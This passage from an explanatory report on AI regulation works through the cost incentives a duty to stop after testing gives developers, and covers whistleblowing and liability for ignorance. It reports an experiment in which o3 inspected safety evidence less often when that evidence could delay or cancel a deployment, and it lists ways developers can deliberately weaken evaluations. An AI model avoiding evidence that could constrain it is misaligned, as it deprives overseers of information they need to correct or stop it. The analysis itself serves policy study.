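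Without a duty to stop, the company would test and, if necessary, add the filter. Its expected cost would be 1 + 10% × (30 + 20) = €6 million, compared with €10 million if it never tests. A duty to stop raises the expected cost of testing to 1 + 10% × 300 = €31 million, so the company would choose not to test.

| Rule | Expected cost of testing | Expected cost of not testing | What the company does |
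|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to stop | €6 million | €10 million | Tests and adds a filter if needed |
| Stop if a test finds danger | €31 million | €10 million | Does not test |
| The same, with a certain €25 million fine for not testing | €31 million | €35 million | Tests |
| Stop unless a test rules out danger | €31 million | €300 million | Tests |

A duty to test can work with a fairly small fine, because a missing test report is much easier to detect than a hidden danger. An "unless" clause needs no separate fine. Letting the company use a filter instead of stopping would also restore its reason to look for dangers, provided the filter reduced the danger enough for everyone else, not just the company.

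*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) offers a loose analogy from an experiment with AI models. All four models always inspected free safety evidence when it created no obligations. When the evidence could lead to the delay or cancellation of a deployment, OpenAI's o3 inspected it only 40% of the time. Removing the threat of cancellation but keeping the duty to fix problems raised this to 86%. Two of the other models always inspected the evidence even when it could delay or cancel a deployment. Companies may behave differently from any of these models.

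A company that tests badly on purpose is a harder problem. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists ways to do this, such as making little effort to draw out dangerous abilities, giving outside testers a weaker version of the system and leaving out important results. Hiring outside evaluators may not solve the problem, since companies may prefer those with easier tests (*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, 2024). A duty to test therefore needs a minimum standard that the company doesn't set.

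Whistleblowers can help when a company has found a danger and hides it. In the example, secretly adding the filter costs €50 million, including expected damages, while stopping costs €300 million. A €600 million fine deters this only if the chance of detection exceeds 250/600, or about 42%. If ten employees know and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 40%, slightly too low. If legal protection raises each employee's chance to 10%, the chance of at least one report rises to 65%. Colleagues influence each other, so the real increase could be smaller, but legal protection would still help most where outside tests can't detect the danger.

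The law can also penalise a company for not knowing what a reasonable test would have shown. The "reason to believe" standard in the Rite Aid order partly does this. Such a penalty removes much of the advantage of ignorance, but it can be unfair when nobody knew how to test for the danger. *Declare and Justify* (2024) notes that developers don't know what their systems can do until they test them, "and sometimes not even then". A fair penalty would therefore depend on which tests were available at the time and whether the company ran them properly.
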